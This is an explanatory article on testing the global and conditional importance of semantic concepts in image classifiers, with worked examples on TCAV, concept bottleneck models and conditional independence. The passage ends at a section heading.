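# Global and conditional importance of semantic concepts in a classifier: what each definition says and what its test shows

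## Background: model outputs, concept scores and independence

An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "malignant nodule". Users often want to know whether properties that are meaningful to people, such as stripes or the outline of a lung nodule, matter to a score. These properties are called semantic concepts. Some research on interpretability, the study of how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, tries to measure how important a concept is to a model.

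Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, distinguished three senses in which a concept can be "important" to a model's output. The output may vary with the concept across a population of inputs, it may still vary with the concept when the other concepts are already known, or it may depend on the concept for one particular input. They wrote each sense as a statistical hypothesis that data can contradict. To understand these hypotheses, the reader needs to know what the output is, how a concept becomes a number, and what it means for two numbers to be independent.

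### The model and its output

Teneggi and Sulam treat a trained model as a fixed encoder f followed by a fixed classifier g. The encoder turns an input x into an embedding h = f(x), a vector of d numbers, where d is often several hundred. The classifier then computes the output ŷ = g(h), the model's score for one chosen class. The classifier can be arbitrarily nonlinear, and the model need not be accurate.

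Capital letters mark random quantities. When we draw an input X at random from a population of images, the embedding H = f(X) and the output Ŷ = g(H) are random too. If the model is deterministic, all the randomness comes from the choice of input.

### From a concept to a score

To compare a concept with an embedding, an analyst must represent the concept as a vector in the same space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard way to learn this vector. The analyst collects inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random inputs. The encoder turns both sets into embeddings, and the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector c_j is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped side. For one class, thirty pictures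 per concept from a search engine were enough. Among several methods, *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists a simpler one that needs no classifier. It subtracts the mean embedding of the examples without the concept from the mean embedding of the examples with it.

Vision-language models make it easier to obtain a concept vector. CLIP, the best known, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both map into the same space, so an analyst can type "stripes" and use the resulting text embedding as the concept vector. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) reported that this works well for everyday concepts such as "red" or "thorns". CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, which dermatologists look for as a sign of melanoma.

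The concept score is the inner product z_j = ⟨c_j, h⟩, computed by multiplying the vectors c_j and h entry by entry and adding the products. If both vectors have length one, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it lies between −1 and 1.

An example with d = 2 is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose two striped examples have embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, 0.28), and two examples without stripes have (−0.6, −0.8) and (0, −1). The means are (0.78, 0.54) and (−0.3, −0.9), and their difference is (1.08, 1.44). Dividing this difference by its length, 1.8, gives the concept vector c = (0.6, 0.8). Let the output for "zebra" be ŷ = h₁ + 2h₂. Three new images give the following values.

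| Image | Embedding h | Stripe score z | Output ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | −0.4 |

For image A, the stripe score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A second concept, "has a tail", has the vector (1, 0). Its inner product with the stripe vector is 0.6, so moving an embedding one unit in the stripe direction also raises its tail score by 0.6. Such overlap is normal, and Kim and colleagues expected it for related concepts such as brown and black hair. It is one reason to ask what a concept adds to the others.

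A concept vector may not represent the concept it is labelled with. Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a random set of pictures yields a concept vector. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes how vectors learned from genuine examples can also differ in meaning between layers of the same network, mix in associated concepts, and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Every hypothesis about importance is therefore, strictly, about the score Z_j.

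### Independence and conditional independence

Two random variables A and B are independent, written A ⊥ B, when knowing the value of B does not change the distribution of A: P(A | B) = P(A). Equivalently, their joint distribution factorises: P(A, B) = P(A)P(B). Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if a score takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the output is the square of the score, their correlation is zero even though the score determines the output.

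A and B are conditionally independent given a third variable C, written A ⊥ B | C, when P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). Someone who already knows C then learns nothing more about A from B. C is called the conditioning set and may contain several variables.

Two concepts can be dependent overall but independent given a third variable. For example, half the photographs in a street collection might be from rainy days. On a rainy day, an umbrella and wet pavement each appear with probability 0.9, independently of each other; on a dry day, each appears with probability 0.1, again independently. Umbrellas then appear in 50 per cent of all photographs but in 82 per cent of those with wet pavement (0.41 divided by 0.5), so umbrellas and wet pavement are dependent. They are independent given the weather, because umbrellas appear in 90 per cent of rainy photographs and 10 per cent of dry ones whether or not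 the pavement is wet.

For concepts, A is the output Ŷ and B is the score Z_j. The conditioning set, if there is one, is usually Z_-j, the scores of all the other concepts on the user's list.

### Null hypotheses, errors and power

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define each notion of importance by first stating what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant over the whole population. This statement is a null hypothesis. Two examples are Ŷ ⊥ Z_j and Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_-j, and a concept can satisfy either without satisfying the other.

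A test is a rule that takes a sample and either rejects the null hypothesis or does not. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here means calling a concept important when, in the chosen sense, it is not. The user picks a significance level α, commonly 0.05. A valid test keeps the probability of a Type I error at or below α for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, since nobody knows which distribution generated the data. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. Many tests compute a p-value, a number that falls at or below α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. The user rejects the null hypothesis when p ≤ α.

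The three images above illustrate how sample size limits a test's power. Their stripe scores and outputs have the same order, with A highest and C lowest. Suppose the images were random draws from a population and the test rejects independence only when the two orders agree perfectly. If output and score were independent, all six ways of pairing three outputs with three scores would be equally likely, so the chance of perfect agreement would be 1 in 6. That is above α = 0.05, so the test can never reject with three images. With four images the chance falls to 1 in 24, about 0.042, and the test can reject. Even then, it would miss most dependences in which the output rises and then falls as the score increases. A failure to reject may therefore result from a small sample or a poorly chosen test, and it does not establish that the concept is unimportant.

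Conditional independence is harder to test than plain independence. If the conditioning variable takes only a few values, as the weather did, we can group the data by those values and test for plain independence within each group. This is impractical for concept scores because they are continuous, so two images rarely share the same values. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, restates a theorem that Shah and Peters proved in 2020 for continuous variables. If a test controls its Type I error at level α uniformly over all conditionally independent distributions with a density, its power in large samples is no higher than α against any alternative, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α. A useful test must therefore make a further assumption, such as that the distribution of Z_j given Z_-j is known.

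All of these hypotheses concern the prediction Ŷ, not the true label Y, which is what the image really shows. A concept can be related to one and not the other. If a broken model gives every scan a malignancy score of 0.3, its output is independent of every concept, even if a nodule's shape is strongly associated with cancer. Conversely, if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin, Y would be independent of every concept, but the output of a fixed model could still depend strongly on the stripe score. Demographic parity, a criterion from fairness research, has the same form. As Raskutti and colleagues describe it, the prediction must be independent of a protected attribute such as sex.

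### Two earlier scores of concept importance

Researchers scored concepts before anyone posed these questions as tests. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For each input of a class, TCAV computes the derivative ∇g(h) · c_j, which is how fast the output rises as the embedding moves slightly in the direction of the concept vector. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which this derivative is positive. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

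In the two-dimensional example the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere, so the derivative along the stripe vector is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and the TCAV score is 1. A derivative of 0.002 would give the same score, because only the sign counts. This makes the score unstable when the derivative is near zero. If a concept's true direction is at right angles to the gradient, roughly (0.894, −0.447), one set of examples might yield the estimate (0.90, −0.44) and another (0.89, −0.46). The derivatives are then 0.02 and −0.03, so the TCAV score is 1 for the first estimate and 0 for the second.

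Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found the same effect in real networks. The variance of the concept vector fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score did not keep falling as N grew. Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard sign with a smooth function, so a derivative close to zero counts as about one half.

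TCAV has a significance test, in which Kim and colleagues retrained the concept vector, typically 500 times, against fresh batches of random images and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This removed some spurious results, including a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class. But the test's null hypothesis is about the average sign of the derivatives, and it can be false even when the output and concept score are independent. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) both have a stripe score of 0.6, with outputs of 1.0 and 1.64. In a population of only these two images, the stripe score is constant, so the output is independent of it, yet the derivative is 2.2 at both points.

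The post-hoc concept bottleneck model of 2022 measures the importance of concepts without gradients. Yuksekgonul and colleagues computed the concept scores of each training input and fitted a linear model to predict the true label from those scores. The model was sparse, meaning that a penalty pushed many of its weights to zero, and the weights served as measures of importance. For skin lesions they used eight concepts, each learned from 50 pairs of images. Blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks made a prediction of malignancy more likely, and regular streaks made it less likely, in line with medical knowledge. The linear model almost matched the original network, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance that a malignant image ranks above a benign one) of 0.947, compared with the network's 0.963. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in a hundred classes, accuracy fell from the original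 network's 70 per cent to 52 per cent.

Teneggi and Sulam object that such weights explain the substitute but not the original model. The substitute also learns from Y, so a concept can get a large weight because it predicts the true label, even if the original classifier ignores it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) further weakened the case for the weights in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They replaced the concept vectors with random ones and got accuracy similar to that of real concept sets of the same size. In a synthetic test, they learned the vectors from pictures unlike those in the task. The fitted linear model still classified every image correctly, even though the concept scores no longer measured the named concepts. When they fed the same scores into the correct rule from concepts to classes, accuracy was 21 per cent.

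Suppose a radiologist receives an importance score of 0.7 for a nodule's spiculation, its spiky outline, and 0.5 for its size. Wenkmann and Garreau give these same two values as what a practitioner might get for a single concept in two runs of TCAV on the same model. The radiologist therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether the gap between spiculation and size is more than variation between runs. A test at level 0.05 limits one kind of mistake. If the output does not depend on spiculation in the sense under test, the chance of declaring it important is at most 5 per cent. Comparing the two concepts takes more than testing each one, because rejecting the null hypothesis for spiculation but not for size may only mean that the test had more power for spiculation.

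## Global importance: does the output vary with the concept at all?

Teneggi and Sulam call a concept globally important when the output and the concept's score are dependent over a population. The null hypothesis for concept j is plain independence, with nothing held fixed:

Ŷ ⊥ Z_j

Under the null hypothesis of independence, P(Ŷ, Z_j) = P(Ŷ)P(Z_j), so two populations of pairs have the same distribution. The first pairs each output with the score of the same image, and the second pairs each output with the score of an unrelated image.

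Suppose a fifth of the photographs in a wildlife collection show zebras, and a classifier outputs 1 for every zebra and 0 for everything else. For simplicity, let the score for "savanna" be either high or low. It is high in 80 per cent of the zebra photographs and 20 per cent of the others, so it is high in 32 per cent of the whole collection.

| Output | Savanna score | Actual share of images | Share under independence |
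|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| 1 | Low | 0.04 | 0.136 |
| 0 | High | 0.16 | 0.256 |
| 0 | Low | 0.64 | 0.544 |

The last two columns differ, so the null hypothesis is false and "savanna" is globally important for "zebra". Half of the images with a high savanna score have an output of 1, compared with about 6 per cent of those with a low score.

### What a rejection asserts

A rejection is evidence that, over this population, the distribution of the output varies with the concept score. A concept counts as important whether a high score makes a high zebra output more likely, as with "savanna", or less likely, as with "underwater".

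Any change in the output's distribution counts as dependence, even if the average stays the same. For example, a dog classifier might output 0.5 for every indoor photograph and either 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, for outdoor ones. The average is 0.5 in both settings, so the output's correlation with the "outdoors" score is zero. But the output varies only for outdoor photographs, so it still depends on the score.

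The population is part of the hypothesis. If we run the same zebra classifier on a second collection, in which 20 per cent of zebra photographs and 20 per cent of the others have a high savanna score, the output is independent of the score. A result about global importance therefore holds for one audit population, the distribution of inputs on which someone tests a fixed model, which may differ from the model's training data.

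Global importance differs from permutation feature importance, a widely used measure of how much a model's error grows when one input feature is shuffled across the data set. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the error grows even though the feature is independent of the target. Two features always have the same value, the model outputs the first minus the second, and the target is random noise with variance 1. The output is 0 on every real input, so it is also independent of the first feature. Shuffling the first feature breaks the match between the two, so the output varies and the expected squared error rises from 1 to 3. The shuffled inputs never occur in the population, whereas the global null hypothesis concerns only the pairs of outputs and scores that do occur.

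### Can two functions of the same embedding be independent?

The output g(H) and the score ⟨c_j, H⟩ are both functions of the same embedding. Teneggi and Sulam raise the worry that two such quantities might always be dependent, which would make testing pointless.

The output and the concept score can be independent even though both are functions of the embedding H. For example, suppose H has two entries, each set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin toss. If the output is the first entry and the score is the second, knowing one gives no information about the other.

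In this example, the classifier's weights (1, 0) are orthogonal to the concept vector (0, 1). Teneggi and Sulam prove that when d is at least 3, orthogonality doesn't determine whether a concept is globally important to a linear classifier Ŷ = ⟨w, H⟩. The output and the concept's score can be dependent when ⟨w, c_j⟩ is zero and independent when it is nonzero, so computing this inner product can't replace a test on data.

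This half of the proof shows that the output and the score can be dependent even when w and c are orthogonal. Teneggi and Sulam draw H uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1. If d = 3, w = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0), then ⟨w, c⟩ = 0, the output is the first coordinate, H₁, and the score is the second, H₂.

The squares of the three coordinates add up to 1, so H₁² can be at most 1 − H₂². If the score is 0.8, the output must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. If the score is 0, the output can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and about 59 per cent of the time it is below −0.6 or above 0.6. The distribution of the output therefore depends on the score.

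We can also compare the joint distribution with the product of the marginals. For a point drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in three dimensions, each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1, so its absolute value exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.2. If two of the coordinates were independent, both would exceed 0.8 in absolute value in 4 per cent of draws. This never happens, because their squares would then sum to more than 1. The two coordinates are therefore dependent, even though their correlation is zero.

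This dependence weakens quickly as the dimension d grows. The correlation between the squared output and the squared score is −1/(d − 1), which is −0.5 for d = 3 but only about −0.002 for d = 512. At d = 512, a test based on that correlation would need roughly two million images to have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting at level 0.05. The sphere example proves the claim, but it is not the main reason to distrust the shortcut in practice.

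The main reason is that real embeddings are not spread evenly in all directions. Suppose the first two entries of H have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both tend to be large for outdoor scenes. With the same w and c as before, the output and the score also have a correlation of 0.5, even though the vectors are orthogonal.

**Independent but not orthogonal.** An example of the converse is harder to construct, because the population has to offset a direct connection between the classifier and the concept. Let c = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so ⟨w, c⟩ = 0.6. Suppose the population consists of four equally likely embeddings, each of length 1 up to rounding.

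| Embedding h | Score z | Output ŷ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| (−0.6, 0.1, 0.79) | −0.6 | −0.28 |
| (0.6, −0.1, 0.79) | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.6 | 0.28 |

All four combinations of score and output occur equally often, so the two are independent. Yet moving any one embedding in the direction of the concept vector would raise its output. In this population, embeddings with more of the concept have a lower second entry, and the two effects cancel exactly.

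The general construction works the same way. Write η for the overlap ⟨w, c⟩, which is not zero. Teneggi and Sulam look for pairs of unit vectors, h⁺ with score η and h⁻ with score −η, that have the same output. If we split each vector into a part along c and a part perpendicular to it, the two outputs are equal exactly when

⟨w_⊥, h⁺_⊥ − h⁻_⊥⟩ = −2η²

where the subscript ⊥ marks the perpendicular part. To generate an embedding, draw one of these pairs at random and then toss a fair coin to choose between its two members. The pair determines the output and the coin determines the score, so output and score are independent. In the table, the first two rows are one such pair and the last two rows are another.

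Such pairs exist when d is at least 3 and |η| is at most √½ (about 0.71). The limit on η comes from using the same number for the overlap and the scores. With scores closer to zero, the same construction works for larger overlaps. d must be at least 3 because every vector is assumed to have length 1. In two dimensions, only two unit vectors share a given score, which leaves very few ways to match the outputs.

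If H follows a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the output and score of a linear classifier are independent exactly when wᵀΣc_j = 0. This condition depends on the population, through Σ, as well as on w and c_j. It reduces to orthogonality of w and c_j when the entries of H are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Independence is harder to obtain when H is not normal. For instance, if the entries of H are independent of one another, a single non-normal entry with non-zero weight in both w and c_j makes the output and score dependent.

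### Why the null hypothesis is usually false

A classifier's output can be independent of a concept, but this is rare in real-world photographs. Zebras appear with grass, daylight and other zebras, and seldom with furniture, so the output of any classifier that recognises zebras reasonably well will be associated with all of these.

In the wildlife example, the classifier's output always equals the true label, so the output depends on the savanna score if and only if the presence of a zebra does. A classifier that used only stripes and one that used only the animal's shape would produce the same table, provided both were always right. For a perfect classifier, the global hypothesis is therefore about the photographs, and testing it reveals little about the classifier.

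Teneggi and Sulam tested twenty concepts for each of ten animal species and found that the concepts were in general globally important, even though half of them were absent from the species. Absent concepts can be important because an attribute that a species lacks can lower the output for that species, and the test detects dependence in either direction. However, a list on which nearly every concept is important does not help anyone decide which ones to investigate.

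Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem with a skin-cancer classifier. They trained a network on images without a particular artifact, a synthetic microscope lens, so it could not learn that the lens was a sign of melanoma. They then audited the network on nine sets of images in which they had inserted the lens into a growing share of the melanomas, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. They measured importance with a linear probe, which scores each concept by how well a linear model can predict it from a layer of the network. The lens's importance rose with the correlation, reaching 12 per cent of the total across nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes.

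Rane and colleagues also used simulated images, where they knew which concepts influenced the network, to measure how much of the variance in a layer each concept could explain by itself. For concepts with no influence, this share grew 8- to 16-fold as their correlation with an influential concept rose from 0 to 0.6.

Rane and colleagues call these results false positives because they want to know whether the network relies on a concept. Both measures examine one concept at a time, so they share the weakness of a test of Ŷ ⊥ Z_j, although neither is such a test. Under Teneggi and Sulam's definition, however, calling the microscope lens important would be correct. If most melanoma images contain the lens and few others do, an accurate melanoma score is higher, on average, when the lens is present. It would be a mistake to infer from this dependence that the network relies on the lens.

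Genetics has long had the same difficulty. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) describes how variants with no biological effect on a trait can still be associated with it. For example, people who share an ancestry may carry those variants and also eat a less healthy diet, which affects the trait.

With enough data, a test can detect dependences too small to matter. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows this for a model's internal representation, though not for its output. The experiment modified the representations of BERT, a language model, to remove information about a chosen concept. Before the change, a test rejected independence between representation and concept in all 20 subsamples of 1,000 examples. Afterwards, on one of the two data sets, it rejected independence in none of the 20 subsamples of 1,000,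 in 4 of 20 with 2,000 examples each, and in 13 of 20 with 5,000. The measured dependence had fallen at least 84-fold, but not to zero. Two auditors testing the same model, one with 1,000 examples and the other with 5,000, could easily reach opposite conclusions.

A global test can reject less readily than a conditional one. *Panning for Gold* (2016), which introduced a framework for testing conditional independence, points out that one-at-a-time tests can have less power even when the explanatory variables are independent of each other. Suppose an output is the sum of ten independent concept scores with equal variances. Each score alone explains a tenth of the variance in the output, and the other nine act as noise. Once we know those nine, the tenth explains all the remaining variance. The one-at-a-time test loses more power as the number of important variables grows, but it can have more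 power than the conditional test when only one variable matters.

### When the global question is the right one

The argument so far counts against global importance only if the aim is to explain how a model arrives at its output. Sometimes the aim is to find out whether the output varies with an attribute at all, for whatever reason.

A hospital might use a model's malignancy score to decide which patients to call back for a biopsy. Even if the model responds only to nodule size, men will get higher scores and more biopsies if their nodules tend to be larger. Comparing men and women with nodules of equal size would remove this difference from the analysis, but men would still be called back more often. An administrator who wants to know whether call-backs differ by sex needs to compare the two groups with nothing held fixed, as demographic parity does. If the hospital has a record of each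 patient's sex, it can test this directly, without a concept vector.

Similarly, if someone uses the zebra classifier to select photographs for a new data set, 80 per cent of the selected images will have a high savanna score, compared with 32 per cent of the original collection. This happens whether or not the classifier responds to the background.

If Ŷ ⊥ Z_j, every quantity computed from the output alone is also independent of the concept score. The hospital could call back patients with an output above 0.3, above 0.7, or between the two, and the call-backs would be unrelated to the concept score in each case. Zero correlation does not guarantee this. In the dog example, a threshold of 0.8 would select only outdoor photographs. Independence describes only the population, though, so a model can still respond to a concept if other influences cancel the effect.

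Ewald and colleagues argue for keeping both questions, using the example of a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which requires an unconditional analysis. The doctor may also want to know whether it is necessary to measure a certain biomarker when all the others are available, and cannot answer both questions with a single importance score. Sesia (2019), in *Rejoinder*, takes the same position in a discussion of genetic studies. His own method tests conditional hypotheses, but he sees little sense in calling either kind the right one in general, because the choice depends on the problem.

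The global hypothesis also has practical advantages. It involves only the output and one concept score, so the answer for "savanna" stays the same if a user adds "grass" to the list of concepts or removes "stripes". Testing it also doesn't require modeling how the concepts vary together. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, say conditional association is substantially harder to estimate because it usually requires predictive models and procedures that account for the joint structure of the features.

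## Global conditional importance: does the concept add anything to the others?

Teneggi and Sulam's second definition compares only images that agree on every other concept on the user's list. They motivate it with a dog classifier whose output may vary with "stick" over a population, yet be independent of "stick" once we know the scores for "tail" and "paws". Concept j has global conditional importance when this null hypothesis is false:

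Ŷ ⊥ Z_j | Z_-j

Under the null hypothesis, images with the same scores on all the other concepts have the same distribution of outputs, whatever their score for concept j. In the two-dimensional example from the background section, images A and C both have a tail score of 0.8, but their stripe scores are 0.96 and 0.00, and their outputs are 2.0 and −0.4. If both images occur in a population, and stripes and tail are the only listed concepts, the null hypothesis for stripes is false.

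The definition comes from statistics. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv wanted to find the few variables, among thousands, on which an outcome such as a disease depends. They called a variable "null" if the outcome is independent of it given all the others. They defined irrelevance one variable at a time because their first idea, finding the smallest set of variables that makes all the others superfluous, fails to give a unique answer in some populations. They called their framework "model-X" because it assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the explanatory variables, X, and assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on them. These assumptions suit an audit of a classifier, where unlabelled images are plentiful and the function from embedding to output may be arbitrarily complicated.

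### Replacing the score with a fresh draw

The null hypothesis has an equivalent form that is easier to test. For each image, keep the output and the other scores, but replace Z_j with a new value Z̃_j, drawn from the distribution of Z_j given Z_-j without looking at the output. The null hypothesis is true exactly when this replacement leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

P(Ŷ, Z_j, Z_-j) = P(Ŷ, Z̃_j, Z_-j)

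Given the output and the other scores, the real score has the distribution P(Z_j | Z_-j, Ŷ). The fresh draw depends only on the other scores, so its distribution is P(Z_j | Z_-j). The two distributions are the same exactly when the output carries no information about Z_j beyond what Z_-j provides, which is the null hypothesis.

In the wildlife collection, the classifier outputs 1 for every zebra and 0 for everything else. We can extend this example by adding a stripe score that is high for every zebra and low for every other animal.

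| Output | Stripes | Savanna | Actual share | Savanna redrawn | Stripes redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 1 | High | Low | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 1 | Low | High | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 1 | Low | Low | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 0 | High | High | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| 0 | High | Low | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 0 | Low | High | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 0 | Low | Low | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.602 |

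Redrawing the savanna score changes nothing, so "savanna" is conditionally unimportant, although it is globally important. Redrawing the stripe score gives almost 12 per cent of the images an output of 1 and a low stripe score, a combination that never occurs in the collection. The null hypothesis for "stripes" is therefore false.

A rejection is evidence that concept j carries information about the output that the other listed concepts lack. As with the global hypothesis, a rejection doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. The effect may occur at only some combinations of the other concepts' scores, because the null hypothesis requires independence at essentially every combination. For example, "snow" is conditionally important even if it shifts the output for "husky" only in photographs where the dog's face is hidden.

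### The link to regression

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores, Ŷ = β₁Z₁ + … + β_mZ_m. Once we fix the other scores, the output is a constant plus β_jZ_j, so it is independent of Z_j if β_j = 0 and otherwise changes whenever Z_j does. Teneggi and Sulam conclude that the null hypothesis holds if and only if β_j = 0, which is why the weights of a linear concept bottleneck model are informative about conditional independence.

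The "only if" half requires Z_j to vary even when the other scores are fixed, a condition they omit. If the other scores determine Z_j, then Z_j is constant given Z_-j. A constant is independent of everything, so the null hypothesis is true whatever the value of β_j. *Panning for Gold* has a version of the result that also covers logistic regression, and it includes this condition by requiring that no variable be perfectly predictable from the others.

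Its example of what can go wrong has two independent variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and a third equal to their difference, Z₃ = Z₁ − Z₂. Any two of the variables determine the third, so all three null hypotheses are true. If the output is Z₁ + Z₂, the coefficients can be (1, 1, 0), but (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1) give the same output for every image. We could not determine whether β₃ is 0, −1 or 1 from any amount of data from this population. If we add even a little independent noise to Z₃, the coefficients become unique, and Z₁ and Z₂ are important but Z₃ is not, as we would expect.

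However, unique coefficients are not always enough. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which Z₂ is the square of Z₁ and the outcome equals Z₂. Only the coefficients (0, 1) fit, yet Z₂ is conditionally unimportant because Z₁ determines it. The proviso must therefore exclude any case in which the other scores determine Z_j, even nonlinearly.

Raskutti and colleagues also extend the link beyond weighted sums. If the output is a smooth function of the listed scores, and Z_j varies continuously when the other scores are fixed, then the null hypothesis is true exactly when the function does not change with Z_j anywhere in the population. This result applies only if the listed scores completely determine the output. The scores in a short list rarely do, because the classifier can use information in the embedding that no listed concept captures.

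### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Suppose a list contains both "stripes" and "striped", with scores A and B that are equal for every image, and let the output be Ŷ = A. Once either score is known, the other adds nothing. Both null hypotheses are therefore true, even though the pair determines the output.

The classifier's formula may even use both scores. Raskutti and colleagues consider a function that averages two identical variables. Raising one variable from 0 to 2 while leaving the other at 0 would raise the average from 0 to 1, so the function depends on each of them. But the two variables are always equal in the population, and conditional independence concerns only the combinations that occur, so the average is conditionally independent of each variable given the other.

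Even when both null hypotheses are true, the output may still depend on the two concepts together. Under the Intersection property, Ŷ ⊥ A | B and Ŷ ⊥ B | A imply Ŷ ⊥ (A, B), but this property does not always hold. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys when it does. It fails whenever an output that varies is a function of A alone and also a function of B alone, as with duplicate concepts.

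For scores with finitely many values, a simple check can rule out a failure of the Intersection property. The check links a value of A to a value of B if some images have both. If the links join all the values into one network, the property holds for every possible output. Exact duplicates fail the check because each value of A is linked only to the same value of B. For continuous scores, *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) gives a strictly positive joint density as a sufficient condition and warns that the property can fail if there is no joint density. Two identical continuous scores have no joint density because all their pairs of values lie on a single line.

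Now suppose the output is still A, but A and B agree in only 99 per cent of images, and each takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. All four combinations occur, so the scores pass the check. The null hypothesis for B remains true, because A fixes the output. A was unimportant when the two concepts always agreed, but it is now important. Its null hypothesis is false because 1 per cent of the images with B = 1 have A = 0, and therefore output 0.

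The amount of information that A adds changes smoothly, even though the verdict jumps. Raskutti and colleagues measure this information by conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the null hypothesis is true. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A adds 0.47 bits to B if the scores agree in 90 per cent of images, 0.08 at 99 per cent, 0.01 at 99.9 per cent and nothing at 100 per cent. The verdict therefore jumps between populations that differ very little.

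Small differences are hard to detect. Only images in which A and B disagree can distinguish the two scores, and a random sample of 100 images has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, in which case A and B look like exact duplicates. Continuous scores have a similar problem. If the output is a weighted sum of two scores plus independent noise, and the scores have a correlation of 0.99, estimating either weight to a given precision takes about 50 times as many images as with uncorrelated scores. *Controlled Variable Selection from Summary Statistics Only?* (2024) describes the same difficulty in genetics, where an important variant is hard to identify if it is highly correlated with an unimportant one.

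Real concept lists contain near-synonyms. The twenty concepts that Teneggi and Sulam tested for "tiger" include "meat", "meat teeth", "hunter" and "stalker". If the test failed to reject the null hypothesis for all four, the output for "tiger" could still depend strongly on whatever they have in common.

Some researchers think that adding redundant variables should not change the importance of the existing ones, and *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) makes this a requirement. In one of its simulations, the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and a third variable, x₃, equals x₁ plus a little noise. The paper's measure, computed with linear regression, still gave x₁ and x₂ roughly equal importance. Under the conditional definition, x₁ remains important as long as the noise is not zero, but it adds much less to the other variables than x₂ does. As with the doctor's biomarkers, the right answer depends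 on the question, because x₃ does not change how well x₁ alone predicts the outcome but does make measuring x₁ less necessary.

### Saturated lists

A list of concepts can be redundant even if no two are synonyms. Suppose d = 2 and the concept vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The scores are then Z₁ = H₁, Z₂ = H₂ and Z₃ = (H₁ + H₂)/√2. Any two of them determine the embedding. For example, if Z₁ = 0.6 and Z₃ = 0.99, then H₁ = 0.6 and H₂ = 0.99 × √2 − 0.6, which is about 0.8. Since the embedding determines the output, the third score adds nothing once we know the other two, so all three concepts are conditionally unimportant. This is true even if the classifier returns the first score, Ŷ = Z₁.

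The example generalises to any dimension. If the vectors of the remaining concepts span the embedding space, their scores determine H, so concept j cannot be conditionally important for any deterministic classifier. With d = 512, this rules out every concept on a list of 513, provided that every 512 of the vectors are linearly independent. An analyst can work this out without running the classifier.

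A single concept can also be redundant on a short list. Scores are inner products, so if c_j is a weighted sum of the other concept vectors, Z_j is the same weighted sum of their scores, and the null hypothesis for concept j is true. *Panning for Gold* treats exact relations between variables as a subtlety readers can ignore, since mild conditions exclude them. That is reasonable for many kinds of measured data, but in an embedding space exact relations are unavoidable once the list is long enough.

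Saturation matters because concept bottleneck models commonly use as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. Teneggi and Sulam use about 20. They argue that people learn only from short explanations, and that with so few concepts, estimating the distribution of one score given the others takes little computation. A short list also avoids saturation, because 19 scores leave at least 493 of 512 dimensions undetermined. The conditional hypothesis therefore makes sense to test on their lists, but it would lose its meaning on lists as long as those in bottleneck models.

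### The verdict depends on the list

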